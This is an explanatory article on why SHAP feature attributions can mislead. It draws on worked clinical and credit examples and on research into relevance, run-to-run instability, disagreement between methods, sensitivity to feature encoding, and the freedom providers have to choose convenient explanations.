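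Günther and colleagues conclude that without further assurances about the model, "one cannot deduce any tangible information" from current local explanations. This goes somewhat further than their theorem. A reader who sees a prediction of 50% and SHAP values that sum to +20 percentage points can deduce that the average prediction is 30%, which is a fact about the model. But if the model might be arbitrarily complex, she can't use the SHAP values to narrow down how it behaves for other patients.

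Some users, such as a patient, may only want to know about their own prediction, and developers of local explanations often advertise them for this purpose. Günther and colleagues reply that nobody can formally judge an explanation method by looking at each explanation in isolation. SHAP runs the model on many inputs besides the patient's, so its output necessarily restricts how the model can behave on other inputs. The reply is persuasive for an auditor who wants to know whether a lender's model treats postcodes as a proxy for race, since that question is about many applicants. Collecting more SHAP explanations wouldn't help the auditor because, as Günther and colleagues argue, any number of uninformative explanations remains uninformative. A patient who is satisfied with a comparison to the average prediction has less reason to worry.

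### An irrelevant feature that gets all the credit

In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) review a series of small models for which they think SHAP gives the wrong answer about which features mattered to a prediction. A doctor who knows the limits described above might still trust SHAP on this question, because it comes closest to what SHAP computes.

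Their smallest example has two yes-or-no features. Turned into a risk model with the familiar features of low oxygen and age over 65, it makes these predictions:

| | 65 or under | Over 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Low oxygen | 40% | 40% |
| Normal oxygen | 10% | 50% |

(The original predicts 1, −0.5 and 1.5 instead of 40%, 10% and 50%. The model makes little medical sense, but only the arithmetic matters here.) The patient is over 65 and has low oxygen, so her predicted risk is 40%. It would still be 40% if she were younger, but it would be 50% if her oxygen were normal.

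The four kinds of patient are equally common in the background data, so the average prediction is 35%. If only her oxygen is known, the expected risk is 40%. If only her age is known, it is 45%, halfway between 40% and 50%.

| Order | Low oxygen adds | Age over 65 adds |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen first | +5 (from 35 to 40) | 0 (from 40 to 40) |
| Age first | −5 (from 45 to 40) | +10 (from 35 to 45) |
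| Average, the SHAP value | 0 | +5 |

SHAP assigns the full five points to age and zero to oxygen, even though oxygen alone determines this patient's prediction. Oxygen's two contributions cancel out. Age's value comes from its effect among patients with normal oxygen, whom SHAP includes whenever it treats her oxygen as unknown, although her oxygen isn't normal.

Létoffé and colleagues define relevance through logic, not averages. A set of features S is sufficient if the prediction stays the same whatever values the other features take:

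$$\text{for every input } x:\quad x_S=v_S \;\Rightarrow\; f(x)=f(v)$$

Here $v$ is the patient, and $x_S=v_S$ means that the input $x$ has the patient's value for every feature in $S$. An *abductive explanation* is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if any feature is removed. A feature is *relevant* if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, and irrelevant otherwise. In the example, {oxygen} is the only abductive explanation, so age is irrelevant.

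Relevance has an equivalent definition based on what could change the prediction. A *contrastive explanation* is a set of features that could change the prediction if they took other values, where no smaller part of the set could do so alone. A feature is relevant exactly when it belongs to at least one contrastive explanation. For this patient, the only one is again {oxygen}.

The problem also occurs in models with more features or with continuous ones. In another of their examples, a decision tree with three features, the only relevant feature gets a SHAP value of 0 and the irrelevant ones get 0.083 and −0.5. Critics could object that both models jump between a few fixed outputs, so Létoffé and colleagues also describe a model with two continuous features whose output never jumps and changes only at a limited rate. They treat changes in its output below a small threshold as no change. The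 relevant feature again gets 0, and the irrelevant one gets 0.5.

### Is relevance the right test?

These examples prove that SHAP values and relevance can conflict completely. That makes SHAP wrong only if "mattered to the model" should mean relevance. Létoffé and colleagues settle this by defining SHAP values as misleading when they don't match relevance.

Age's +5 is a correct average of two effects. Learning that the patient is over 65 raises the expected prediction from 35% to 45% if nothing else is known, and adds nothing once her oxygen is known. But a doctor at the bedside already knows the patient's oxygen. If the doctor uses the SHAP values to find what produced the 40% prediction, she'll look at the wrong feature.

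Relevance doesn't distinguish large effects from small ones, though. In a logistic regression with 40 features, every feature with a nonzero weight is relevant to the exact prediction, including one that moves the risk by a hundredth of a percentage point. Even for the same model and patient, relevance also depends on whether the question is about the exact prediction or only about which side of a threshold it falls on. The earlier intensive-care model predicted a risk of 60% for an older patient with low oxygen. Both features are relevant to the 60%, because changing either one changes the number. If the hospital only sorts patients into those above and below 25%, low oxygen is sufficient to put this patient in the higher group, because it means a risk of at least 30% at any age, and age becomes irrelevant.

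The definition also covers every combination of feature values, so, like interventional SHAP, it includes patients who can't exist. A set of features can fail to guarantee the prediction just because an impossible combination of oxygen and age would change it.

Létoffé and colleagues quote a recent defence of SHAP based on its "demonstrated effectiveness", its contributions to discoveries in leading journals and the more than 34,000 citations Lundberg and Lee's paper had received by May 2025. They rightly answer that popularity can't establish rigour, and want researchers to reassess the most significant conclusions that depend on SHAP. But constructed models don't show how often SHAP ranks an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in a clinical model. A hospital would have to check its own model, which it can do easily for a few important patients by altering the top-ranked feature and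 seeing whether the prediction changes.

### Corrected scores

Létoffé and colleagues would keep Shapley's rule and replace only the value function that SHAP puts into it. Sarpong and Commey note that Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness proof leaves the choice of value function open. In the corrected scores, the value function is 1 for any group of features sufficient for the prediction and 0 for any other group.

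In the worked example, the value is 0 when neither feature is known, 1 when only oxygen is known, 0 when only age is known and 1 when both are known. Oxygen adds 1 and age adds 0 in either order, so oxygen scores 1 and age scores 0. With this value function, a feature gets a score of zero exactly when it is irrelevant. The scores also work for models that predict categories, such as one of several diagnoses, without turning the categories into numbers.

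The corrected scores no longer measure how much a feature changes the prediction. For the intensive-care patient with a predicted risk of 60%, neither feature is sufficient alone, so both get 0.5, whereas SHAP gave 17.5 points to oxygen and 12.5 to age. The corrected scores don't show that oxygen has the stronger effect, or whether either feature raises or lowers the risk. They also don't add up to the difference between the prediction and the average, as SHAP values do, a property many users like.

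They are also hard to calculate. Software can quickly check whether a set of features is sufficient for some kinds of model, but for complex models this would take far too long. For those models, the group's tool, nuSHAP, checks only a sample of cases, such as the training data, and counts a set as sufficient if no case in the sample contradicts it. When there are many features, few sampled cases will match the patient on even three or four of them, so a set can pass because no case in the sample could have contradicted it. nuSHAP also estimates the Shapley values from a random sample of feature orders, so its scores depend on chance.

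Létoffé and colleagues compared SHAP with nuSHAP on ten tabular datasets and a set of handwritten digit images, using five kinds of model. They explained 50 cases from each tabular dataset and 20 images, and gave nuSHAP the same sampled inputs as SHAP. They measured how well the two rankings agreed on the top five features, with most of the weight on the first three. A score of 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no overlap.

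The average agreement was 0.84 for the iris flower dataset, between 0.3 and 0.4 for a census income dataset, and 0 for the digits. Létoffé and colleagues conclude that the two tools' results are essentially uncorrelated. That seems too sweeping given the 0.84, although iris has only four features, so two top-five lists can hardly differ much. Where the rankings disagree, the experiment can't show which is right, because it has no independent measure of importance. It does show that the conflict between SHAP and relevance arises in ordinary trained models, at least when both tools work from a sample. nuSHAP was slower on several small problems but faster on the larger ones, averaging 49 seconds per digit compared with 281 for SHAP.

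### Correlated features and retraining

These proofs all concern a model that already exists. *The Attribution Impossibility* (May 2026) considers what happens when a developer could equally well have ended up with a different one. It proves that when features are collinear, meaning that they largely carry the same information, no ranking of them from a single trained model can be faithful, stable and complete at once. "Complete" here describes the ranking, not the sum of the attributions.

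One training run may produce a model that relies mostly on the first of the two correlated blood pressure measures from earlier, while another run produces a model that relies mostly on the second. If the ranking is faithful to each model, the two measures must swap places between runs. The hospital could keep the ranking stable by declaring the measures tied, but then the ranking would be incomplete.

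The size of the problem depends on the kind of model. For boosted trees, the paper gives the factor by which the dominant feature is overweighted as

$$\frac{1}{1-\alpha\rho^2}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the features and $\alpha$ describes how much of the signal each tree captures. With a correlation of 0.9 and an $\alpha$ of 0.5, the factor is about 1.7. For the lasso, a form of linear regression that drops features it can do without, the factor is infinite at any positive correlation. In a random forest, by contrast, the imbalance shrinks as the number of trees grows, because the trees' preferences for one measure or the other average out.

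The proof comes with 305 theorems in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. This protects well against errors of deduction, but Lean can't check whether the assumptions fit a hospital's data. According to the paper, the fault is not in SHAP, which "correctly computes Shapley values for each model". If an engineer only wants to know what the deployed model does, a ranking can still be right even if retraining would have changed it. A researcher who publishes the ranking as a finding about patients has a bigger problem, because another training run on the same records could have put the other blood pressure measure first.

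## Experiments that repeat or disturb the same explanation

A doctor who asks twice for an explanation of the same prediction may get two different lists of features. Retraining the model can cause this, as the proof about correlated features showed. So can the explainer's random sampling, a slightly different blood pressure reading, or a switch from SHAP to LIME. Experiments need to change one of these at a time, because the difference has a different meaning for each cause.

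| What changes | What stays the same | What a different explanation means |
|---|---|---|
| The explainer's random draws | Model, patient, method | At least one explanation is inaccurate |
| The trained model | Patient, method | The models may rely on different features |
| The patient's data, slightly | Model, method | The model may react abruptly, or the explanation may be noisy |
| The explanation method | Model, patient | The methods may measure different things |

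The first row assumes that both runs estimate the same SHAP values, such as those computed with all the training data as background, so only one set of numbers can be right.

### Running SHAP again on the same model

Hwang and colleagues use the term *explanation multiplicity* for when repeated runs of one explanation pipeline on the same case give substantively different explanations. In their opening example, a neural network gives a loan applicant a 94% probability of being a bad credit risk. One SHAP run ranks the loan amount, existing loans and the loan's duration as the top three features. Another run, with the same network and applicant, ranks savings, the checking account and credit history as the top three.

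This applicant is an extreme case because no feature ranked in her top three in four or more of five runs, while the median case in the same dataset had three such features. To measure how common the problem is, Hwang and colleagues used four datasets: German Credit, Diabetes, ACS Income (a US census survey) and Give Me Some Credit, where the task is to predict serious payment delays. On each dataset they trained a decision tree, a random forest, XGBoost and two neural networks. One of the networks, the FT-Transformer, adapts the design used in language models to tables.

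They used separate random seeds for the model and the explainer. A seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices, so they could keep the model and vary only the explainer, or the reverse. To test the explainer, they explained each case five times, each time with a new random sample of 100 background cases, and compared all ten pairs of runs. These are the results for the FT-Transformer with Kernel SHAP:

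| Dataset | Cases | Features | Pairs with different top-three lists | Pairs with a different leading feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% | 4.4% |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% | 5.9% |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | 24% | – |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% | 42.9% |

Hwang and colleagues describe the figures for the top three as the share of pairs that differ by more than a random reference. They measure the difference by *Jaccard distance*, which is 1 minus the fraction of all the listed features that appear on both lists. Two lists that share two of their three features contain four different features in total, so their distance is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. For the reference, they shuffled one ranking moderately in two different ways and calculated the average distance between the results. On German Credit, this reference was 0.298. Replacing a single feature exceeds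 it, because that gives a distance of 0.5, so the 24% to 49% are the pairs in which at least one of the top three features changed.

A change in the third-ranked feature may not matter much to an applicant who wants to know the main reason for a decision. On German Credit and Diabetes, the feature with the largest average attribution over the five runs ranked first in about 96 to 97% of individual runs. On Give Me Some Credit, it ranked first in only 70.2%, and for about two thirds of the borrowers, the top feature was not the same in all five runs.

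Give Me Some Credit has ten features, so Kernel SHAP could try all 1,024 groups of features, and the choice of background cases should be the only source of these differences. German Credit has 65,536 groups, and Kernel SHAP tried 1,024 of them. The seed did not control which groups it tried, so the German Credit results reflect the random choice of groups as well as the random choice of background cases.

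Explanations can vary much more between runs when a dataset has many features. Hwang and colleagues also explained predictions for heart rhythm disorders, using 278 features from the records of 420 patients. Kernel SHAP kept ten features per explanation, and two runs on the same patient shared only about half of them on average. The top three features differed in 78 to 84% of pairs of runs, and the top feature differed in 34 to 38%. A cardiologist who saw only one of these lists could not tell which features another run would replace.

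### Why a common measure of stability missed the problem

Many studies measure stability by the Euclidean distance between two sets of attributions. Hwang and colleagues found almost no pairs whose distance exceeded their random reference, even where the top-three lists often differed.

An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose six features have attributions of 5.0, 4.8, 4.6, 4.4, 4.2 and 4.0 percentage points in one run, and the same numbers in reverse order in the next. The top three features become the bottom three, even though no attribution changes by more than one point and the Euclidean distance between the runs is only 1.7 points.

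The reference for this distance is also lenient. It compares explanations that each divide 40 percentage points among the features partly at random. For German Credit, the resulting threshold is about 13 points, so the two runs in the example would count as very similar. A doctor who reads the sizes of the attributions would see that all six features matter about equally, but a rejected applicant who gets only the three main reasons would not.

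Hwang and colleagues suggest that attributions close in size may also explain why a confident prediction can have an unstable explanation. They compared predictions above 90% or below 10% with predictions between 40% and 60%. Explanations were generally more stable for the confident predictions, but for several types of model they were less stable on Give Me Some Credit, a dataset in which only 6.7% of borrowers had serious payment delays. A confident prediction of low risk can consist of many small attributions, which a little noise can reorder.

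### Retraining the model

Exact Tree SHAP has no sampling noise. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) reports zero variance across ten runs on the same input. A hospital that retrains its model can still get a different explanation for the same patient, because the new model may use the features differently.

How much retraining changes an explanation depends on what is random in training. Neural networks start from random weights, and many use dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics* (2025) gives these two causes for the varying SHAP ranks in its networks for molecular data. Most networks also train on random batches of cases, which is a third cause.

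Thackshanaramana retrained XGBoost on the same data with different seeds, got identical SHAP rankings, and concluded that training variance explains none of the differences between explanations. But by default, XGBoost uses every case and every feature for each tree, so changing the seed doesn't change the model. In the same paper, pairs of small neural networks had an average rank correlation of 0.552 between their SHAP values (1 means the same ranking, 0 no relation), and about a third of the pairs were below 0.5.

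*The Attribution Impossibility* reports unstable SHAP rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. In one of its examples, a credit model has two correlated features, income and debt-to-income ratio, and each can rank first in about half of 20 retrainings. A lender that cites the top feature as its main reason for refusing credit could give a different reason after every retraining.

Hwang and colleagues used separate seeds, so they could compare the effects of retraining the model and resampling the background. Retraining generally changed explanations more on the small datasets, German Credit and Diabetes, while resampling changed them more on the two large ones. They caution that this doesn't prove dataset size is the cause. Still, a hospital with a few hundred patients shouldn't expect a better sampling method to remove most of the instability.

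Choosing only the most accurate models may not make their explanations more consistent either. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) compares neural networks with nearly the same accuracy, using attribution methods other than SHAP. On image data, requiring the accuracies to be closer barely changed how well the networks' attributions agreed. Networks that differed only in their random starting weights often had markedly different attributions.

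Some clinical rankings stay stable when the data are resampled. *Machine learning prediction of oxygen therapy in pediatric Mycoplasma pneumoniae pneumonia* drew 100 random samples with replacement from 165 children and ranked the features in each by their average absolute SHAP value. Five features, including two blood markers of inflammation or tissue damage, each ranked in the top five in 98 to 100 of the samples. This is good evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on a few unusual children. It shows that the ranking is stable under retraining only if the researchers refitted the model to each sample. The ranking also averages over many children, so it can be stable even when the explanations for individual children are not.

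### Changing the type of model

Thackshanaramana's main experiment compares the SHAP rankings of four kinds of tree model and a logistic regression, all trained on 24 datasets. It includes only the cases for which all five models predicted the same class. In 35.4% of the 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation was below 0.5. The correlation averaged 0.676 between pairs of tree models and 0.415 between a tree model and the logistic regression.

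For people in a census dataset, the top features in XGBoost's explanations were mostly marital status, relationship and occupation, while those in the logistic regression's explanations were education, sex and age. An auditor looking for sex among the top features would flag the logistic regression and pass XGBoost, although both models put these people in the same income class.

Thackshanaramana calls the models "prediction-equivalent", but they only had to predict the same class. One model could give a patient a 51% risk and another 95%, and their SHAP values would have to differ because they sum to different totals. The study also used Tree SHAP for the tree models and Kernel SHAP for the logistic regression, so part of the gap may come from the explainers. The basic explanation for the gap is still sound, because a logistic regression without added interaction terms can't represent an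 interaction in log-odds and has to approximate it by changing the weights of individual features.

### Changing the patient's data slightly

An explanation should sometimes change after a small change in the input, even though doctors would like it to stay the same when blood pressure readings vary by a few points from one minute to the next. Suppose a model predicts a 30% risk for a systolic pressure below 90 and 10% otherwise, and half the background patients are below 90. The SHAP value for blood pressure is +10 percentage points at 89 and −10 at 91. This change correctly reflects the jump in the model's prediction at 90, which an unchanged explanation would hide.

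Experiments with noisy inputs should record whether the prediction changed, as well as the explanation. If the prediction changed, the developer should look at the model. If the prediction barely changed but the top features did, the model may have switched between features that carry similar information, or the explainer may have added sampling noise.

A preprint from August 2026 tested SHAP on data from 1,100 patients with different cancers by adding random noise and leaving out features. The sets of selected features had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.778 and a rank correlation of 0.858. In lists of ten features, a similarity of 0.778 means that nearly nine are the same. This is much better than the results for heart rhythm disorders, but the two studies disturbed different things, so the numbers don't show that SHAP works better for cancer. The preprint also concludes that the model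 captures robust biological signals, because the same gene kept appearing. That doesn't follow, because if one hospital's laboratory had processed its samples differently and the model had learned to recognise this, the pattern would survive added noise just as well.

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, propose a general score for such tests:

$$\text{ERI}(x)=\frac{1}{1+\Delta(x)}$$

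Here $\Delta(x)$ is the average distance between the explanation of case $x$ and its explanations after small changes. The changes can be noise in the input, redundant features, retraining, or a gradual shift in the data. If the explanation stays the same, the score is 1. Sengupta and colleagues report widespread failures of popular methods, including SHAP, on data such as brain signals, movement sensors and electricity demand.

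The score can depend on the unit of the attributions, unless the chosen distance ignores the unit. An average change of two percentage points gives 1/(1 + 2) = 0.33 if the attributions are in percentage points, but 1/(1 + 0.02) = 0.98 if they are in probabilities. Some of the highest-scoring methods measure how strongly a feature is associated with the outcome over the whole dataset. As expected, these measures stay steady when one patient's data change, but they don't explain that patient's prediction.

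### Switching to another method

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compares six methods on the same models: Kernel SHAP, LIME and four methods based on gradients, which measure how the output reacts to tiny changes in the input. One dataset, COMPAS, contains seven facts about each of 4,937 US defendants and a label for their predicted risk of reoffending. The study ran the sampling methods either until more samples made no significant difference or with many more samples than usual, so sampling noise can't explain much of the disagreement.

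For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants, meaning that features ranked high by one method tended to be ranked low by the other. The methods generally disagreed more on German Credit, which has 20 features in this version, and more still on news articles, where every word is a feature. On images, however, Kernel SHAP and LIME had an average rank correlation of 0.90 when the features were whole regions of the picture.

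Explanation methods disagree partly because they measure different things. In the earlier model that predicts 50% at age 70 and 45% at age 71, age 70 has a SHAP value of +20 points because the average prediction is 30%. A method that reports the change over the next year gives −5 points, and both values are correct. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) argues that most of the disagreement comes from differences in how the methods measure effects, more than from differences in their quality. Sarpong and Commey consider disagreement informative only if the methods share a value function and a baseline, among other settings. They recommend first checking that both methods explain the same output and divide the data into the same features.

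Clinical papers that compare SHAP with LIME report very different levels of agreement.

| Study | Agreement between methods |
|---|---|
| Hepatitis C stages | SHAP and LIME share one to four of the top five features |
| Diabetes | The highest rank correlation among three methods is 0.11 |
| Heart failure | SHAP and LIME have the same top three features |

*Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification* compared the top five features from SHAP and LIME. The two lists overlapped most for the random forest, with four shared features for every stage, and least for logistic regression, with 2.5 on average. But SHAP's list was based on many patients, and LIME's on one representative patient. A blood test can matter greatly for that patient and little for most others, so the lists could differ even if both methods worked perfectly.

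*Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* also included permutation importance, the loss of accuracy when a feature's values are shuffled. SHAP values don't depend on whether predictions are correct. If a model has learned to rely on a meaningless feature, that feature can have large SHAP values even though shuffling it doesn't reduce accuracy. The study concludes that reporting only one method gives clinicians incomplete information. That is reasonable, but reporting three lists of features helps only if the paper also explains what each one measures.

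*Heart failure risk prediction based on machine learning and interpretability analysis* used SHAP and LIME to explain the same model. Both methods ranked a measure of the heart's pumping strength first, diabetes second and age third, and the study calls these features "indisputably the core predictors". The agreement makes it less likely that the ranking is an accident of one method. But if the model had learned something false about diabetes, both explanations would have reflected it. Both methods also run the model on altered copies of patient records, and the same unrealistic copies can distort both explanations.

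### What a repeatable explanation proves

If two runs on the same model and patient produce different top features, at least one has misestimated the SHAP values. Two identical runs don't prove that either is correct. A program that answered "age" for every patient would be perfectly stable and get the highest possible score on Sengupta and colleagues' index. They say the index complements tests of whether explanations are faithful to the model and doesn't replace them.

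Repeating an explanation also doesn't fix the problems described in earlier sections. Interventional SHAP gives the same result every time for the model that reacts only to impossible patients, but the attribution is still about patients who don't exist. With fixed background data, the exact SHAP values for the two models that behave in opposite ways at age 70 will both be +20 in every run.

Trained models show the same gap when a k-means summary serves as background data. In Hwang and colleagues' experiments, explanations computed with this summary hardly varied between runs. But on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, their top three features differed from those found with the full training background in 78 to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model. For the decision tree, the figure was 89% with k-means and 6% with ordinary random samples, although explanations from random samples varied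 more between runs.

For the neural networks, some of this gap may have another cause, because their outputs, unlike the decision tree's, didn't match exactly between the two sets of runs. K-means probably does badly on the decision tree because a tree splits patients at thresholds. Averaging a patient whose kidney value is 1 with one whose value is 3 gives a typical patient with a value of 2, who may end up in a branch that neither real patient reaches.

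### More background cases

The simplest remedy for sampling noise is a larger sample. *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2022) trained a neural network to predict deaths in hospital from intensive-care records. The researchers drew 100 background samples of each size tested and used each sample to rank the features over 13,476 admissions. To compare two rankings, they divided each into quarters and checked whether corresponding quarters contained the same features and whether neighbouring features were in the same order. A score of 1 means full agreement.

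| Background cases | Same features in each quarter | Same order of neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.868 | 0.432 |
| 500 | 0.904 | 0.557 |
| 1,000 | 0.924 | 0.644 |

The broad groups were fairly stable even with 100 background cases, but the exact order was still unreliable with 1,000, especially in the middle of the ranking. These rankings also combine thousands of admissions, which should cancel out much of the noise that a doctor would see in a single patient's explanation.

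SHAP values computed with a given background are averages over its cases, so by the usual rule for averages, ten times as many cases should cut their variance to a tenth. Yuan and colleagues' results roughly fit this rule. When the background grew from 100 to 1,000 cases, the variance of the SHAP values for age fell from 153 to 11.

Hwang and colleagues used up to 1,600 background cases. For the FT-Transformer on Give Me Some Credit, the share of pairs with different top-three lists fell from 49% to 19%. On Diabetes, using all 313 training cases as background reduced the share to practically zero. On German Credit, about 9 to 13% of pairs still differed for the neural networks with the full background, because Kernel SHAP still sampled groups of features.

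If the time grows in proportion to the number of background cases, using 1,600 instead of 100 would extend the 24-hour calculation for this dataset to around 16 days. That may be too long for a whole dataset, but the calculation for a single patient would take less than three minutes, and a hospital can wait that long before an important decision.

### Better samples and other value functions

Choosing the 100 background cases more carefully helps less consistently. The *compress then explain* method selects cases that together resemble the training data as closely as possible. On Give Me Some Credit, it reduced the share of pairs with a different leading feature from 42.9% to 32.0%. But the share rose from 4.4% to 4.9% on German Credit and from 5.9% to 7.3% on Diabetes.

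Other methods improve the choice of feature groups. *Shaping Up SHAP* (2023) proposes a version of Kernel SHAP that selects groups layer by layer, where a layer contains groups of similar size. It tests the method by explaining ten cases from each dataset 20 times and comparing which features appear. Selecting whole layers leaves less to chance. With 40 features, for example, only 80 groups contain either one feature or all but one, so a program can try them all. Using only those 80 groups would always produce the same explanation for a fixed background, but it can miss effects that appear only in medium-sized groups, such as an interaction among four features.

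Observational SHAP explanations also vary between runs. Hwang and colleagues compared the method with Kernel SHAP on the Diabetes dataset, using the same two neural networks. Two runs had the same top three features in 83.9% of comparisons with observational SHAP and in 77.0% with Kernel SHAP. Observational SHAP used 1,000 random samples and Kernel SHAP used 100 background cases, so the comparison doesn't show that the value function caused the difference.

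### Averaging over several models

More background cases can't remove differences between retrained models. *The Attribution Impossibility* recommends training at least 25 models and averaging each feature's importance score over them, which it says reduces the share of reversed pairs to below 1%. Features that carry the same information then come out as ties. The paper also gives a formula for the number of models needed to rank two features:

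$$M=2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the average difference between the two features' importance, and $\sigma$ is how much this difference typically varies between models. If age is one point more important than kidney function on average and the difference typically varies by three points, the hospital needs 25 models. If the two are equally important, no number of models is enough to rank them, and the hospital should report a tie.

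The paper's short code example trains 25 XGBoost models with default settings and different seeds. Thackshanaramana's experiment suggests that all 25 would be identical. To get any variation, the analyst also has to turn on random sampling of cases or features.

A ranking by average importance describes what models trained on these records tend to rely on. This is useful to a researcher, but not to a patient whose prediction comes from one model. The hospital could solve this by deploying all 25 models and averaging their predictions. Because SHAP values are linear in the model, averaging each feature's 25 values for a patient would then explain the combined prediction, as long as the values were all computed with the same background data and in the same unit.

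If several models are available, Thackshanaramana suggests calculating the average rank correlation between their explanations of a case. A fifth model agreed 89.2% of the time when the correlation among four models was above 0.7, and 34.1% of the time when it was below 0.5. A hospital could use the correlation to decide which explanations to withhold, but it would have to set its own thresholds, because Thackshanaramana offers no guarantee that 0.7 and 0.5 work on other data.

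### Reporting a range

Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting several runs instead of one. For the loan applicant from their opening example, five runs gave these results:

| Feature | Range of the attribution, in percentage points | Range of ranks | Runs in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 2.8 to 6.5 | 1 to 4 | 3 of 5 |
| Checking account | 2.5 to 6.5 | 1 to 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Loan amount | 1.8 to 8.8 | 1 to 6 | 3 of 5 |
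| Credit history | 0.5 to 4.7 | 3 to 11 | 3 of 5 |
| Duration | 1.5 to 7.0 | 2 to 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Existing loans | 0.4 to 8.4 | 2 to 11 | 1 of 5 |

The ranges overlap so much that the bank has no basis for naming three main reasons. Calculating them lets the bank see the problem before it writes to the applicant, though it doesn't make the explanation more stable. Ranges for attributions are not enough by themselves, because readers mostly use the order of the features. Hwang and colleagues note that an earlier method for calculating intervals for SHAP and similar explanations was not tested for whether the rankings agree.

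Averaging the extra runs also improves the estimate. If Kernel SHAP tries every group of features, the average of five runs with 100 background cases each equals the result of one run with all 500. An analyst with enough computing time for 500 cases is better off splitting them into five runs, which takes about the same time and also shows how much the values vary.

Running the explainer five times on one model measures only the explainer's sampling noise. In the credit model with income and the debt ratio, exact SHAP values for the deployed model would be the same in every run, but the top feature could still change the next time the model is retrained.

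## How data preparation and interested parties can change an explanation

A hospital can record a patient's age in years or in ten-year bands, and race in eight categories or in two. These are ordinary decisions, usually made in good faith before anyone trains a model, but they can move a feature far up or down SHAP's ranking of features by importance.

### Grouping ages

Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) measured this in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, using XGBoost models and 2018 US census data from Virginia. One dataset has 46,144 people and 8 features and is used to predict who earns more than $50,000. The other has 25,524 people and 16 features and is used to predict who has public health insurance.

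For one person in the income data, age was the most important feature. The researchers divided the age range into 12 equally wide bands and replaced each age with the median age in its band. Age fell to fifth place, even though they hadn't changed the model or the explainer.

In an invented example, a lender's model calculates default risk, in percent, as 60 minus the applicant's age, plus 5 if the applicant has high debt. The five background applicants are 30, 45, 45, 45 and 60 years old, and none has high debt. A 30-year-old with high debt applies. An analyst explains the model's prediction for her twice, first with exact ages and then with each age replaced by the median of its group, "under 50" or "50 and over".

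| | Exact ages | Two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Age used for the applicant | 30 | 45 |
| Average prediction | 15% | 12% |
| SHAP value of age | +15 | +3 |
| SHAP value of high debt | +5 | +5 |
| Total | 35% | 20% |

SHAP compares the applicant's value with the values in the background data. Being 30 is unusual among these applicants, but being under 50 is typical, so age loses most of its SHAP value when it is recorded only as "under 50", and debt then ranks first.

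The second explanation also has the wrong total: it adds up to 20%, while the model's prediction for her is still 35%. Some checks would miss this error. Hwang and colleagues count an explanation as faithful if its total leads to the same yes-or-no decision as the model's own output, so the second explanation would pass their test if this lender refuses everyone above 18%.

In another set of experiments, the researchers grouped the ages before training and trained a new model for each grouping. Age then moved by as many as 20 places in the ranking for some people, which is possible with eight features only because the ranking lists the categories of a feature separately. Where age had been the top feature, it often fell by three to five places. These shifts are harder to interpret than the change for the person whose model stayed the same, because retraining can change an explanation by itself.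 Broad age bands are also less useful to a model than exact ages, so a lower rank may describe the new model correctly.

### Splitting and merging categories

Most models need numbers, so analysts often use *one-hot encoding*, which turns a category into yes-or-no columns, one for each possible value. A smoking field becomes two columns, "smoker: yes" and "smoker: no", and SHAP treats them as two features.

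Suppose a dataset records smoking in two columns, one for smokers and one for non-smokers. A model adds 6 points of risk if the first column is 1 and another 4 if the second is 0, and half the background patients smoke. A smoker then gets +3 for the first column and +2 for the second. If age gets +4, it ranks first, although smoking contributes 5 points in total. Hwang and colleagues therefore add up the SHAP values of a feature's columns before judging its importance. Separate columns also give interventional SHAP another way to create impossible patients, since it can take the two values from different people and mark one patient as both a smoker and a non-smoker.

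Merging categories can make a feature look less important. The census data have eight racial categories, some with few people, so analysts commonly combine the small ones into "other". Hwang and colleagues tried several groupings. On the insurance data, putting White and Black people into one category and everyone else into another brought the importance of race close to zero. They suspect that being White is a strong signal for the model and that the merged category dilutes it. At least 98% of the explanations with merged categories still led to the model's original decision, so their faithfulness check would hardly have detected the change.

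An auditor who reads "race: 0.0" needs to know which racial categories the analyst used. In this case, the researchers had trained the model on the original categories, so it could still treat White and Black people differently.

### When the examined party picks the explanation

The person who makes these decisions often works for the organisation whose model is being examined. A bank that has to justify a refusal usually chooses the model, encoding, background data and explanation method, and decides which explanation the applicant sees. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2022) recounts research showing that a provider can even conceal a feature's role on purpose.

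Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that the problem can arise without deliberate concealment. They call a context *adversarial* when the provider and the recipient of an explanation have opposed interests, as when the applicant wants grounds to contest the refusal and the bank wants to prevent a challenge. Because a complicated model's decision has no single true reason, they argue, the bank can choose the most convenient of many defensible explanations without saying anything false.

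A bank can choose among many explanations, because they vary with the method and the model, as in the experiments described earlier. Bordt and colleagues also found more than 100 different changes that would have reversed the decision for a single applicant in the German Credit dataset, and a bank could give any of them as its advice.

Another of their experiments shows that an explanation can look sensible even when the model is usually wrong. The researchers trained one model on real breast cancer diagnoses and another on random ones. The first was right 96% of the time and the second 36%, but their SHAP explanations were hard to tell apart.

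Bordt and colleagues argue that people trust human experts, who also choose how to justify themselves, because of long acquaintance. A doctor who gives bad reasons will eventually lose her patients' confidence, whereas a rejected applicant typically gets one letter and can't test it. A regulator could narrow the bank's choice by prescribing the explainer and the background data, but the bank could still pick a model with a convenient explanation.

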